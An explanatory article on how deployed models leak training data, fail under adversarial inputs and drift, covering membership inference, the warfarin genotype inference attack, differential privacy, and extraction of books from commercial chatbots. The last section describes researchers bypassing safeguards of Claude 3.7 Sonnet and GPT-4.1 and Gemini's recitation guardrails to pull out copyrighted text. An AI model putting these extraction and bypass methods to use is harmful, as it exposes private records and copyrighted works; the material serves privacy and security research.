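# How deployed AI models leak training data, fail under adversarial inputs and drift as they keep learning

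## What a deployed model can give away and how it can change

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from numbers fitted to examples. It is deployed once outsiders can send it inputs or download it. A deployed model can fail in three ways without anyone breaking into a server. Outsiders can infer information about the examples used to train it. Someone can get a wrong answer from it by slightly altering an input. And if the developer keeps training it, its answer to the same question may change.

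The study of deliberate attacks like these is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of the field, numbered AI 100-2. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may tamper with the data at the training stage, which is called poisoning, or attack the finished model at the deployment stage. The goal may be to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs, obtain restricted information or, with generative systems, get around the owner's restrictions on use.

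The same authors note that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure, but nobody has such proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. The authors also leave out failures that no attacker causes, which include much of the change that comes from further training.

### A small classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. It has 1,000 past records, each with two numbers (admissions in the past year, long-term conditions) and the outcome. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

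z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1, a patient with one admission and two conditions gets z = 1.1 and p = 0.75, so the model's confidence score for the answer "will return" is 75%.

Training searches for good weights. The loss on a record measures how far off the model was, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true outcome. The loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, if the patient returned and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, if not. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. If the patient returned, it is −0.25 for the first weight, −0.50 for the second and −0.25 for the constant. The training algorithm adjusts the weights and the constant by a small step opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.525 and 0.85, the constant becomes −0.975, and the patient's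 score rises from 75.0% to 77.7%. The training loss is the average over all the records, and the algorithm repeats such steps until that average stops falling.

The training step lowered the loss on this patient's record. A finished model therefore tends to have a lower loss on its training records than on fresh ones, and many privacy attacks on classifiers test for that gap. The step also raised the score of a patient whose record it didn't use, one with no admissions and one condition, from 45.0% to 46.9%. The model uses the same weights for all inputs, so further training on some of them changes its answers to others.

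A model with only two weights and a constant cannot store 1,000 records. A neural network combines many weighted sums and may have billions of weights, so it has room for memorisation, which means that its weights encode particular records as well as general patterns. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data. If that holds for the systems in use, a developer who removes all memorisation also makes the model less accurate.

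### Who can see what

The hospital now puts its classifier behind a query interface. A doctor elsewhere who can submit two numbers and get a score back, but can't see the weights or records, has black-box access. Someone who has the weights has white-box access and can calculate any gradient. Vassilev and colleagues instead use "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

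Some black-box interfaces return confidence scores, while others return only the chosen label. Withholding the scores makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, because researchers have designed privacy attacks and misleading inputs that need only the label. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use white-box access to develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on the real target. This often works because models trained separately for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

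### What an attacker learns about the training data

People often confuse the names of three attacks on training data, which are easiest to tell apart by what the attacker learns.

Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, and the attacker must already hold that record. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) describes the usual method of checking the model's loss on the record and guessing "member" if it is low. At the hospital, an attacker who knows a patient's two numbers and outcome queries the model, reads the confidence score and calculates the loss from it. A loss of 0.02, where the training average is 0.30, suggests that the record was in the training set. This is weak evidence because an easy case has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016)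 introduced a more demanding method that uses "shadow models", imitations that the attacker trains on known records to learn how outputs for members and non-members differ.

If a model's training set holds only patients with a certain disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis, as *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out. Because a single fact like this can do harm, average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. An attack may do little better than chance overall and still identify a few people with near certainty, so researchers also report how many training-set members an attack finds at a fixed, low rate of false alarms.

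Model inversion yields either a hidden attribute of a person or a picture of what a class looks like. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on data protection law, describes the first kind, in which someone with access to a model and partial records on some people recovers variables missing from those records. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for reconstructing a representative of a class. The result identifies nobody when the class is a label such as "ship", but in a face recogniser each class is one person, and the result is a blend of that person's photographs.

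Inversion may not reveal training data at all. *Algorithms that Remember* claims that the recovered values will be more accurate for people in the training set than for others. However, the 2016 membership paper reports that inverting a pharmacogenetic model, which predicts drug response from genes, gave almost identical results for both groups. The two claims may apply to different models, since the gap in accuracy should grow with memorisation. Where there is no gap, the attacker has exploited a general pattern, and a patient who never gave the hospital any data is as exposed as one who did.

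Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves, word for word or nearly so. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes it from statistical inference because the model reproduces fragments of its training data directly. The usual target is a model that generates text or images. An attacker can have it generate a large amount of output, then use membership inference to identify the passages that came from training. Classifiers can also leak training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) recovers training examples from a classifier's weights without needing a candidate record.

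Researchers still don't agree on names for the attacks that extract information from a model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) puts model inversion under "training data extraction", while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes six attacks in the same area.

| What the attacker learns | Name in Vassilev and colleagues | Name in *Securing AI Systems* |
|---|---|---|
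| Whether a record was in the training set | Membership inference | Membership inference |
| A missing attribute of a person | Attribute inference | Attribute inference |
| What a typical member of a class looks like | Model inversion | Model inversion |
| An actual record, from a model's weights | Data reconstruction | Data reconstruction |
| An actual record, from a generative model's output | Training data extraction | Data extraction |

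The term "training data inversion" has no settled definition. The NIST glossary has no entry for it, or even for "model inversion". It most naturally means extracting training data, but some writers may use it for reconstructing a class.

### Differential privacy

A developer can limit membership inference and extraction together by adding randomness to training, usually as noise in the gradients. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, puts a number on the limit. Let D be the hospital's 1,000 records and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. Let M be the randomised training procedure, so that M(D) is the model it produces, and let S be any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

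P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome a patient might fear by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The parameter ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values protect more. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the model would not depend on the data at all, so it would be useless.

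The formula also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would say "this patient was in the data". The left side of the formula is the chance of a correct accusation, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false one. If the attacker accepts 1% false accusations and δ is negligible, ε = 1 caps the rate of correct accusations at 2.7%. This cap loosens quickly as ε grows. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a companion bound: the false positive rate plus e^ε times the false negative rate must be at least 1 − δ. At ε = 5, with the same 1% of false accusations, the two bounds together still allow an attacker to find up to 99.3% of members.

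The same survey describes δ (delta) as the probability that the guarantee may fail. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) distinguish "graceful" failures, in which a somewhat weaker bound still holds, from "catastrophic" ones, in which part or all of the dataset is exposed. The formula alone permits both. For example, a procedure that published the full record of one of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random, would satisfy it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Developers therefore need a δ far below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues add that the common methods do not fail catastrophically.

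People disagree about how hard it is to choose ε. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that practitioners now have sufficient guidance. Vassilev and colleagues count the choice among the main challenges, and note that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is over 300 million. Ponomareva and colleagues report values below 1 for simple statistics and up to 10 for deep learning, and think even a weak guarantee is worth having. Near ε = 10, the formula alone rules out very little about a single record. But the theoretical analysis assumes a worst case, and real leakage may be much smaller. Auditors estimate the real leakage by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and then attacking the model to find them.

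The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five admissions on file and the hospital protects each admission separately, the guarantee for the patient is weaker than for a single admission. Differential privacy also does not stop inferences from general patterns. If the data show that people with three conditions are usually readmitted, anyone can apply that pattern to a neighbour who was never in the hospital.

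### Inputs made to mislead

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Attackers can use gradients to find it, much as training does to adjust the weights, but they keep the weights fixed and change the input in whichever direction raises the loss. They may want a particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. The change can also be physical. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

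Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The study covers only one product, but it suggests that a defence against subtle mathematical changes also has to handle crude ones. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels.

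### Data drift and training drift

A model can also become unreliable without an attack. In data drift, conditions in the world change while the model's weights stay the same. If the hospital opens a follow-up clinic and fewer patients return, the model still gives the patient with one admission and two conditions a 75% chance of returning, which is now too high. Training drift is a change in the model's behaviour through further training, intended or not. When the hospital retrains the model on this year's records, the same patient gets 60%. Retraining is a common remedy for data drift, so data drift often leads to training drift.

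A fixed set of test inputs can distinguish data drift from a change in the model. Under data drift alone, the model returns the same answers as before, and only their accuracy falls. If the answers change, someone may have changed the weights. The check takes more care with a language model, because its output is usually partly random and the operator can alter its behaviour without any training, by editing the standing instructions or the documents it retrieves for each query.

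How much training drift users face depends on how the developer maintains the model. A frozen model's weights never change, so researchers can take their time studying its behaviour, but if the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the information they contain. Many developers replace a model at intervals, so each version stays fixed for a while and users can compare it with the previous one. Others use a form of continual learning in which they train the model continuously on what users do, so a tester's results may be out of date within hours.

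Attackers can also exploit continuous training. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it learned from its conversations in real time. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in such cases the attackers prepared their material after the model's release, expecting the model to learn from it in the next update.

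Repeated training on the same records also weakens their privacy guarantee. The simplest accounting method adds the ε values of successive runs, so twelve monthly runs at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 12 over a year. Finer methods can give a lower total.

A model can have one of three properties and lack the others: confidentiality of its training data, stability under changed inputs, and constancy over time. A frozen model stays constant, but an outsider may still extract its training records or change its answers by slightly altering the input. Differential privacy protects the records but does not guarantee stability under altered inputs.

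## The warfarin dosing model: inferring a patient's genes from a prediction

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it widely to prevent strokes. One patient may need ten times as much as another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, so doctors start with a standard dose and adjust it over weeks or months of blood tests. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height account for 54% of the variation in dose. By early 2013, researchers had published more than 50 papers seeking formulas to predict a patient's dose from their genes and medical background.

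In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could use such a formula in reverse to work out a patient's genes from their dose. They called this attack "model inversion". In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, it is attribute inference.

### The model and the attacker

The model follows the work of the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which gathered records from 21 sites in nine countries. It is a linear regression, which works like the hospital's readmission classifier except that its weighted total is the predicted dose. It was fitted to records from 2,644 patients, with another 853 patients set aside for testing. These records are public, with identifying details removed, and stand in for similar datasets that researchers keep private even when they publish the resulting formula.

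The attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the patient's stable dose, the one the doctor eventually settled on. The attacker also knows how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be, since studies often publish both. In one version of the test, the only other things the attacker knows about the patient are age, race, height and weight, while in the other the attacker knows everything in the record except the genes.

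The main target is a single position in VKORC1. Each person has two copies of the gene, and each copy carries either G or A at that position, so the possible genotypes are G/G, A/G and A/A.

### How the algorithm works

The attacker does the following:

1. Write out every complete record that matches what they know about the patient, filling in each possible value of whatever they don't know, including the genotype.
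2. Run each of these records through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, and by how likely the patient's real dose would be if the model had predicted that dose.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

In symbols, the total for a genotype v is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

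where the sum runs over the candidate records x that have genotype v. Here f(x) is the predicted dose, y is the real dose, π gives the probability of y when the model outputs f(x), and each p is the frequency of one attribute value. For a linear regression, the attacker can take π from a bell curve whose width is the model's published error.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the attacker knows everything except the patient's genotype. The patient takes 3.2 mg a day, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 mg. The fit in the table is e^(−d²/(2 × 0.5²)), where d is the gap between the predicted and the real dose.

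| Genotype | Prior | Predicted dose | Fit | Prior × fit | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 mg | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 mg | 0.278 | 0.111 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 mg | 0.923 | 0.185 | 62.3% |

Genotype 3 was the least likely of the three at 20%, and is now the most likely at about 62%. This result depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so the accuracy that benefits the patient also helps the attacker. If the standard deviation were 1 mg instead of 0.5 mg, genotype 3 would reach only about 35% and the attacker would choose genotype 2, at 51%.

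Fredrikson and colleagues show that this rule makes the fewest expected mistakes given what the attacker has. The attacker knows only how common each value is on its own, so for their proof the researchers have to assume how the attributes are related. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that adds the least information beyond the known frequencies. Here, that distribution comes from multiplying the frequencies, as if age, race, weight and genotype were unrelated. These attributes are often related in medical data, so the rule can fall short of the best possible attack.

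### How well it worked

The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model trained directly on the patient records to predict the genotype, used as a ceiling, did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. An attacker could therefore get from the dosing formula most of what a linear model could have learned about this gene from the records.

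The attack failed on CYP2C9. Guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model improved on that. An attacker can recover an attribute only if it affects the output clearly enough.

The attack was 3 points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training set than for the 853 outside it (4 in the paper's introduction). *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* noted that this gap is small next to the total gain of 22 points. But when the researchers divided the data afresh 100 times, the attack still did better on the training patients on average (p < 0.01).

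### The cost of adding noise

Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that attributes stay hidden, but people had proposed it for medical data in the hope that it would help. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore tested two differentially private methods. The first adds noise to the function that the regression minimises during training. The second produces a noisy artificial copy of the dataset, from which anyone can train a model. The researchers built 100 private models at each of five privacy budgets, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 100.

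With the noisy regression at ε = 1, the attacker's guesses about VKORC1 were only about 5 points better than the baseline, with no detectable difference between patients inside and outside the training set. At ε = 20, most of the protection was gone. The artificial datasets revealed more about VKORC1 than the noisy regression did at every ε. Two methods with the same ε can therefore differ in how well they hide a gene, because ε does not measure how much of the link between gene and dose remains after noise is added.

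A simulated clinical trial tested what the noise would do to patients. It drew patients from the 853 outside the training set and simulated each one under three starting doses: a fixed 10 mg a day, the dose from the ordinary model, and the dose from a private model. A physiological model predicted how each patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while simulated doctors adjusted the dose under rules from a real trial. The simulation then used published rates to convert the predicted clotting levels into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

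At privacy budgets up to ε = 5, patients on the private models generally fared worse than patients on the fixed dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. At ε = 20 and above there was some evidence of a benefit, but the attack worked almost as well as it did on the ordinary model. At no tested budget was the gene hidden and the patient better off. The fixed dose uses no genetic data and so reveals none, so a hospital that needed strong privacy would have done better to use the fixed dose than a private model.

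This was a simulation with two methods from the early 2010s and a small training set, and differential privacy reduces accuracy more when there are fewer records. Randomised trials had also not yet confirmed that genetic dosing helps real patients. The result is good evidence against those two methods for this drug, but weaker evidence about medical models in general.

### From genes to faces

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), three of the same researchers, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended the attack to models that return confidence scores. They attacked decision trees built from lifestyle surveys and could estimate whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. They also attacked a face recogniser, which takes a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it has learned to identify.

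The survey attack looks for one missing answer, so the attacker can try each possibility. A photograph has thousands of pixels, too many to try every combination, so the face attack uses gradient ascent. The attacker picks a name, starts from some image, and calculates how the score for that name would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. They adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate these changes by altering the image slightly and watching the score.

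Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable images of people's faces using only a person's name and access to the model. But in *The Secret Revealer*, Jia judged that earlier attempts had not produced convincing results even on simple neural networks, and presented a stronger method for deep ones.

The 2015 paper also tested a simple countermeasure, rounding the confidence scores. Suppose that lightening one pixel raises a score from 0.6132 to 0.6137. If the interface reports one decimal place, the attacker sees 0.6 both times and can't tell whether the change helped. Rounding has almost no effect on ordinary users, because the name at the top of the list is usually the same. The paper concluded that rounding, along with a variant of decision-tree training that takes privacy into account, can avoid these kinds of attacks with negligible loss of usefulness.

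That conclusion doesn't cover every attack. Rounding doesn't stop someone who has the model's weights, because they can calculate the exact score. Withholding the scores altogether protects more than rounding does, but label-only attacks are still possible. The warfarin attack didn't use confidence scores at all. A clinic could round the predicted dose to the nearest half milligram, but that would change it by at most 0.25 mg, which is half the standard deviation in the example above. Rounding coarsely enough to hide the gene would also give doctors a less accurate dose.

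### Is this a leak at all?

Some privacy researchers deny that such results show a breach of privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued this in a 2016 blog post. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) summarise his view that statistical inference is just science and should not count as a privacy threat.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about census data. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer. If we learn that a 40-year-old man smokes, we can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, but the studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers established the link before he was born. The prediction also depends on what we put in, and changes if we replace "smoker" with "non-smoker". On this view, if the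 prediction were a privacy violation, most medical research would count as an attack.

The argument fits the warfarin case well. The link between VKORC1 and dose was already in the medical literature, so an attacker could have used it without this model. The 36% baseline makes the model look more revealing than it is, because it describes someone who ignores the patient's dose, their race and everything doctors know about the drug. An attacker would also have achieved most of the 22-point gain against patients who never took part. The argument does not cover the 3-point gap between the two groups, which comes from the participants' own records.

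Jayaraman and Evans tested the objection by comparing attackers who have a model with attackers who don't. An attacker without a model can still use imputation, a method survey researchers have studied since the 1970s, which fills in missing answers using patterns in other people's records. If an attacker with a model does no better than imputation, the model hasn't helped the attacker.

One neural network, trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records, predicted which surgical procedure a patient had. Another, trained on 50,000 US census records, predicted whether a person earned over $90,000. For the hospital model, the attacker had to pick out the Hispanic patients from 10,000 candidates, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were right, by the number of other complete records the attacker held. In the last two rows, the attacker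 combined imputation with access to the model.

| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference. Black-box access without imputation did no better than random guessing, at 28%. In a separate test of average accuracy across four attributes, always guessing the most common value beat three of the published or adapted attacks in three of the four cases. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that earlier attacks, including the 2014 one, revealed nothing an attacker couldn't have learned without the model. They did not rerun the 2014 algorithm in that comparison, but they included a later attack whose designers had reported better results.

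White-box access greatly helped attackers who held few records. The attacker takes the records of some patients whose ethnicity they know, labels them all as Hispanic, and runs them through the network. Some of the network's neurons, its individual weighted sums, respond more strongly when that label is correct. The attacker finds the ten that do so most reliably and uses them to score the patients whose ethnicity is unknown. With only 50 records, this attack was roughly twice as successful as imputation. In the census data, about 6% of the candidates were of Asian race. With 500 records from the least populous areas, imputation identified them with 46% precision, and the white-box attack alone reached 85%.

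Even so, the information seems to come mostly from general patterns. Among the hospital candidates, the white-box attack confidently identified an average of 38.6 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. After Jayaraman and Evans removed these patients from the training set and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. Memorisation may have contributed to the original exposure of the 15 or so who were no longer exposed, but the new cases suggest that retraining itself changes who is exposed.

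They also compared candidates inside and outside the training set of a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1. The white-box attack's top guesses were right 49% of the time inside the set and 48% outside it. This is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because differential privacy is designed to make those two numbers similar. The defence did not stop the attack, which worked about as well on the hospital data as it had without differential privacy, and slightly better on the census data.

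That seems to conflict with the warfarin study, where ε = 1 nearly stopped the attack. The reason may be that the warfarin attacker saw only the predicted dose, so noise that made the dose inaccurate also hid the gene, whereas the later attacker could read the model's neurons. The noise cut the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but some neurons still correlated with ethnicity.

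So McSherry's argument holds when the pattern is already public, as it largely was for warfarin, but is weaker when only the model's owner has enough data to see it. If a company released a model trained on customers unlike any in public records, outsiders could make guesses about those people that they could not have made before. Jayaraman and Evans count this as a privacy risk even if no individual's record has leaked, and point out that a person harmed by a correct guess has no reason to care where it came from.

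The source affects which remedies work. Staying out of the study, or training with differential privacy, guards against memorisation, but neither prevents inference from a general pattern. The only remedy left is to limit who can use the model or how much it reveals. Fredrikson and colleagues also suggested restricting access wherever a model cannot provide both privacy and clinical accuracy, but researchers who have already published their dosing formula in a journal can no longer do that.

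## Extracting training text from commercial language models

The warfarin attack recovered one missing attribute per patient, and most of what it revealed came from a general pattern. Training-data extraction can recover far more from a language model, but only text that the model has memorised. Researchers have prompted commercial models to produce thousands of consecutive words from books in their training data.

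### Why next-token training memorises text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training goes through real documents and adjusts the weights at each position to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The loss is the same as for the hospital's classifier.

A model can lower its loss on much of a document using general knowledge of language. For example, "prescription" is a good guess after "the doctor wrote a". But no general rule predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number or the exact wording of a novel's tenth page, so the model can lower its loss on those tokens only by encoding them in its weights.

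A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the chance of generating the whole passage is less than one in a thousand trillion. At 0.9 per token the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is 61%, so a modest gain per token can make a rare passage likely.

Earlier work found that extraction rises consistently with both repetition in the training data and model size, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Each extra copy of a passage adjusts the weights in the same direction again, and a larger model has more room to store it. Longer prompts also help, because a run of 50 tokens usually appears in only one document, while the same five words may appear in thousands. Luo and colleagues assume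 that extra correct context never makes recovery less likely, and their tests support this for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right.

For diffusion language models, the position of the context also matters. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), Wang and Asokan took 100-token passages and showed the model 50 tokens of each. Showing it 25 tokens at each end recovered up to three times as many passages exactly as showing it the first 50.

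### Measuring extraction

The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. The model continues by choosing the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens, about 38 words, match the original exactly.

The standard test gives a yes or no for each passage, but chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can leak a passage on one try and not on the next. The probabilistic version therefore calculates p, the chance that the model produces the exact 50 tokens on a single try. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 1 13B had a p of 0.1431, or about one in seven, for a passage from *The Great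 Gatsby*. The standard test missed this passage because the greedy continuation differed slightly from the book.

If the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *Gatsby* passage, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8569¹⁰, or 78.7%. The number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success q is ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the chance of success on a single try.

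| Chance on one try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.31% | 78.7% | Nearly 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

A passage that leaks once in a thousand tries would look safe in a small test, but it could still appear regularly in a service that answers millions of queries if enough users entered the right prompt.

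Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate p exactly by running the passage through the model once. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 gives no token probabilities and that Google's interface for Gemini gives only the 20 highest. Chatbots also tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, so the standard test finds little memorised text even when the model has memorised a lot.

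### Extractions from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training sequences from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with only black-box access. In 2023, another team that included Carlini showed that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could reproduce individual training images. The model also filled in hidden parts of an image more faithfully when the image was in its training data.

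Also in 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT, which had safeguards that GPT-2 lacked. A simple, repetitive prompt unrelated to the extracted text bypassed them. The researchers couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

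### Four commercial models and thirteen books

These studies left open whether anyone could extract a whole book from a commercial model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025.

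They chose thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. Most came from a list of books that, according to an earlier study, Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, had heavily memorised. As a control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it.

In phase 1, the researchers gave the model the first part of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and told it to continue word for word. They went on to phase 2 only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of the opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which took many more attempts for GPT-4.1 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

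In phase 2, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, wrote a phrase such as "THE END", or reached a limit on requests. They then joined the replies and compared them with the book.

Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. To calculate it, they did the following:

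1. Find every run of words that appears identically in the book and the output.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the length of the book.

If a model reproduces 70 words of an 80,000-word novel, gets one word wrong, and reproduces the next 45, these count as one passage of 115 matching words. A separate run of 60 words doesn't count, so near-verbatim recall is 115 / 80,000, or 0.14%. The measure misses some copying, including passages that come out in the wrong order, but it is unlikely to count coincidental matches.

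The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The cost covers phase 2 only.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed in phase 1 | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
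| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers had picked books that were likely to work. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which they recovered at least 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Three more of its results were 32% or higher. Phase 1 failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, and for the control novel.

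A low percentage can still mean a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. The same procedure recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. The model instead wrote new scenes with the book's characters and plot, which may matter in copyright law but do not count as extraction.

A low percentage also doesn't show that the model memorised little. Under the main procedure, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. This variant gave the model more of each book, so its results aren't directly comparable, but it shows that the main procedure missed text the model could reproduce.

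For similar reasons, the four *Harry Potter* percentages cannot be used to rank the models. Each comes from a single run, with settings the researchers tuned for each model to extract as much text as they could. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition changed the result substantially. In phase 2, the researchers also had to get past Gemini's guardrails against reciting copyrighted text. They did not try the phase 1 bypass on Gemini or Grok, which might have changed those models' figures. Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the others, or that any of the four resists extraction better. Such conclusions would require a larger study that tests the models under the same conditions, and runs on Claude often cost over $100 each.

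The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### When a match proves memorisation

None of the four companies fully discloses its training data, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer from the models' output that a passage was in that data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that a good language model can produce some text simply because the text is predictable. To show memorisation, they argue, researchers must show that the model produces training text more readily than similar text outside its training data.

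In the extreme case, a prompt contains a passage and tells the model to repeat it. The model will do so almost perfectly whether or not the passage was in its training data, so the output is not evidence of what it was trained on. The same problem affects a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B output a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

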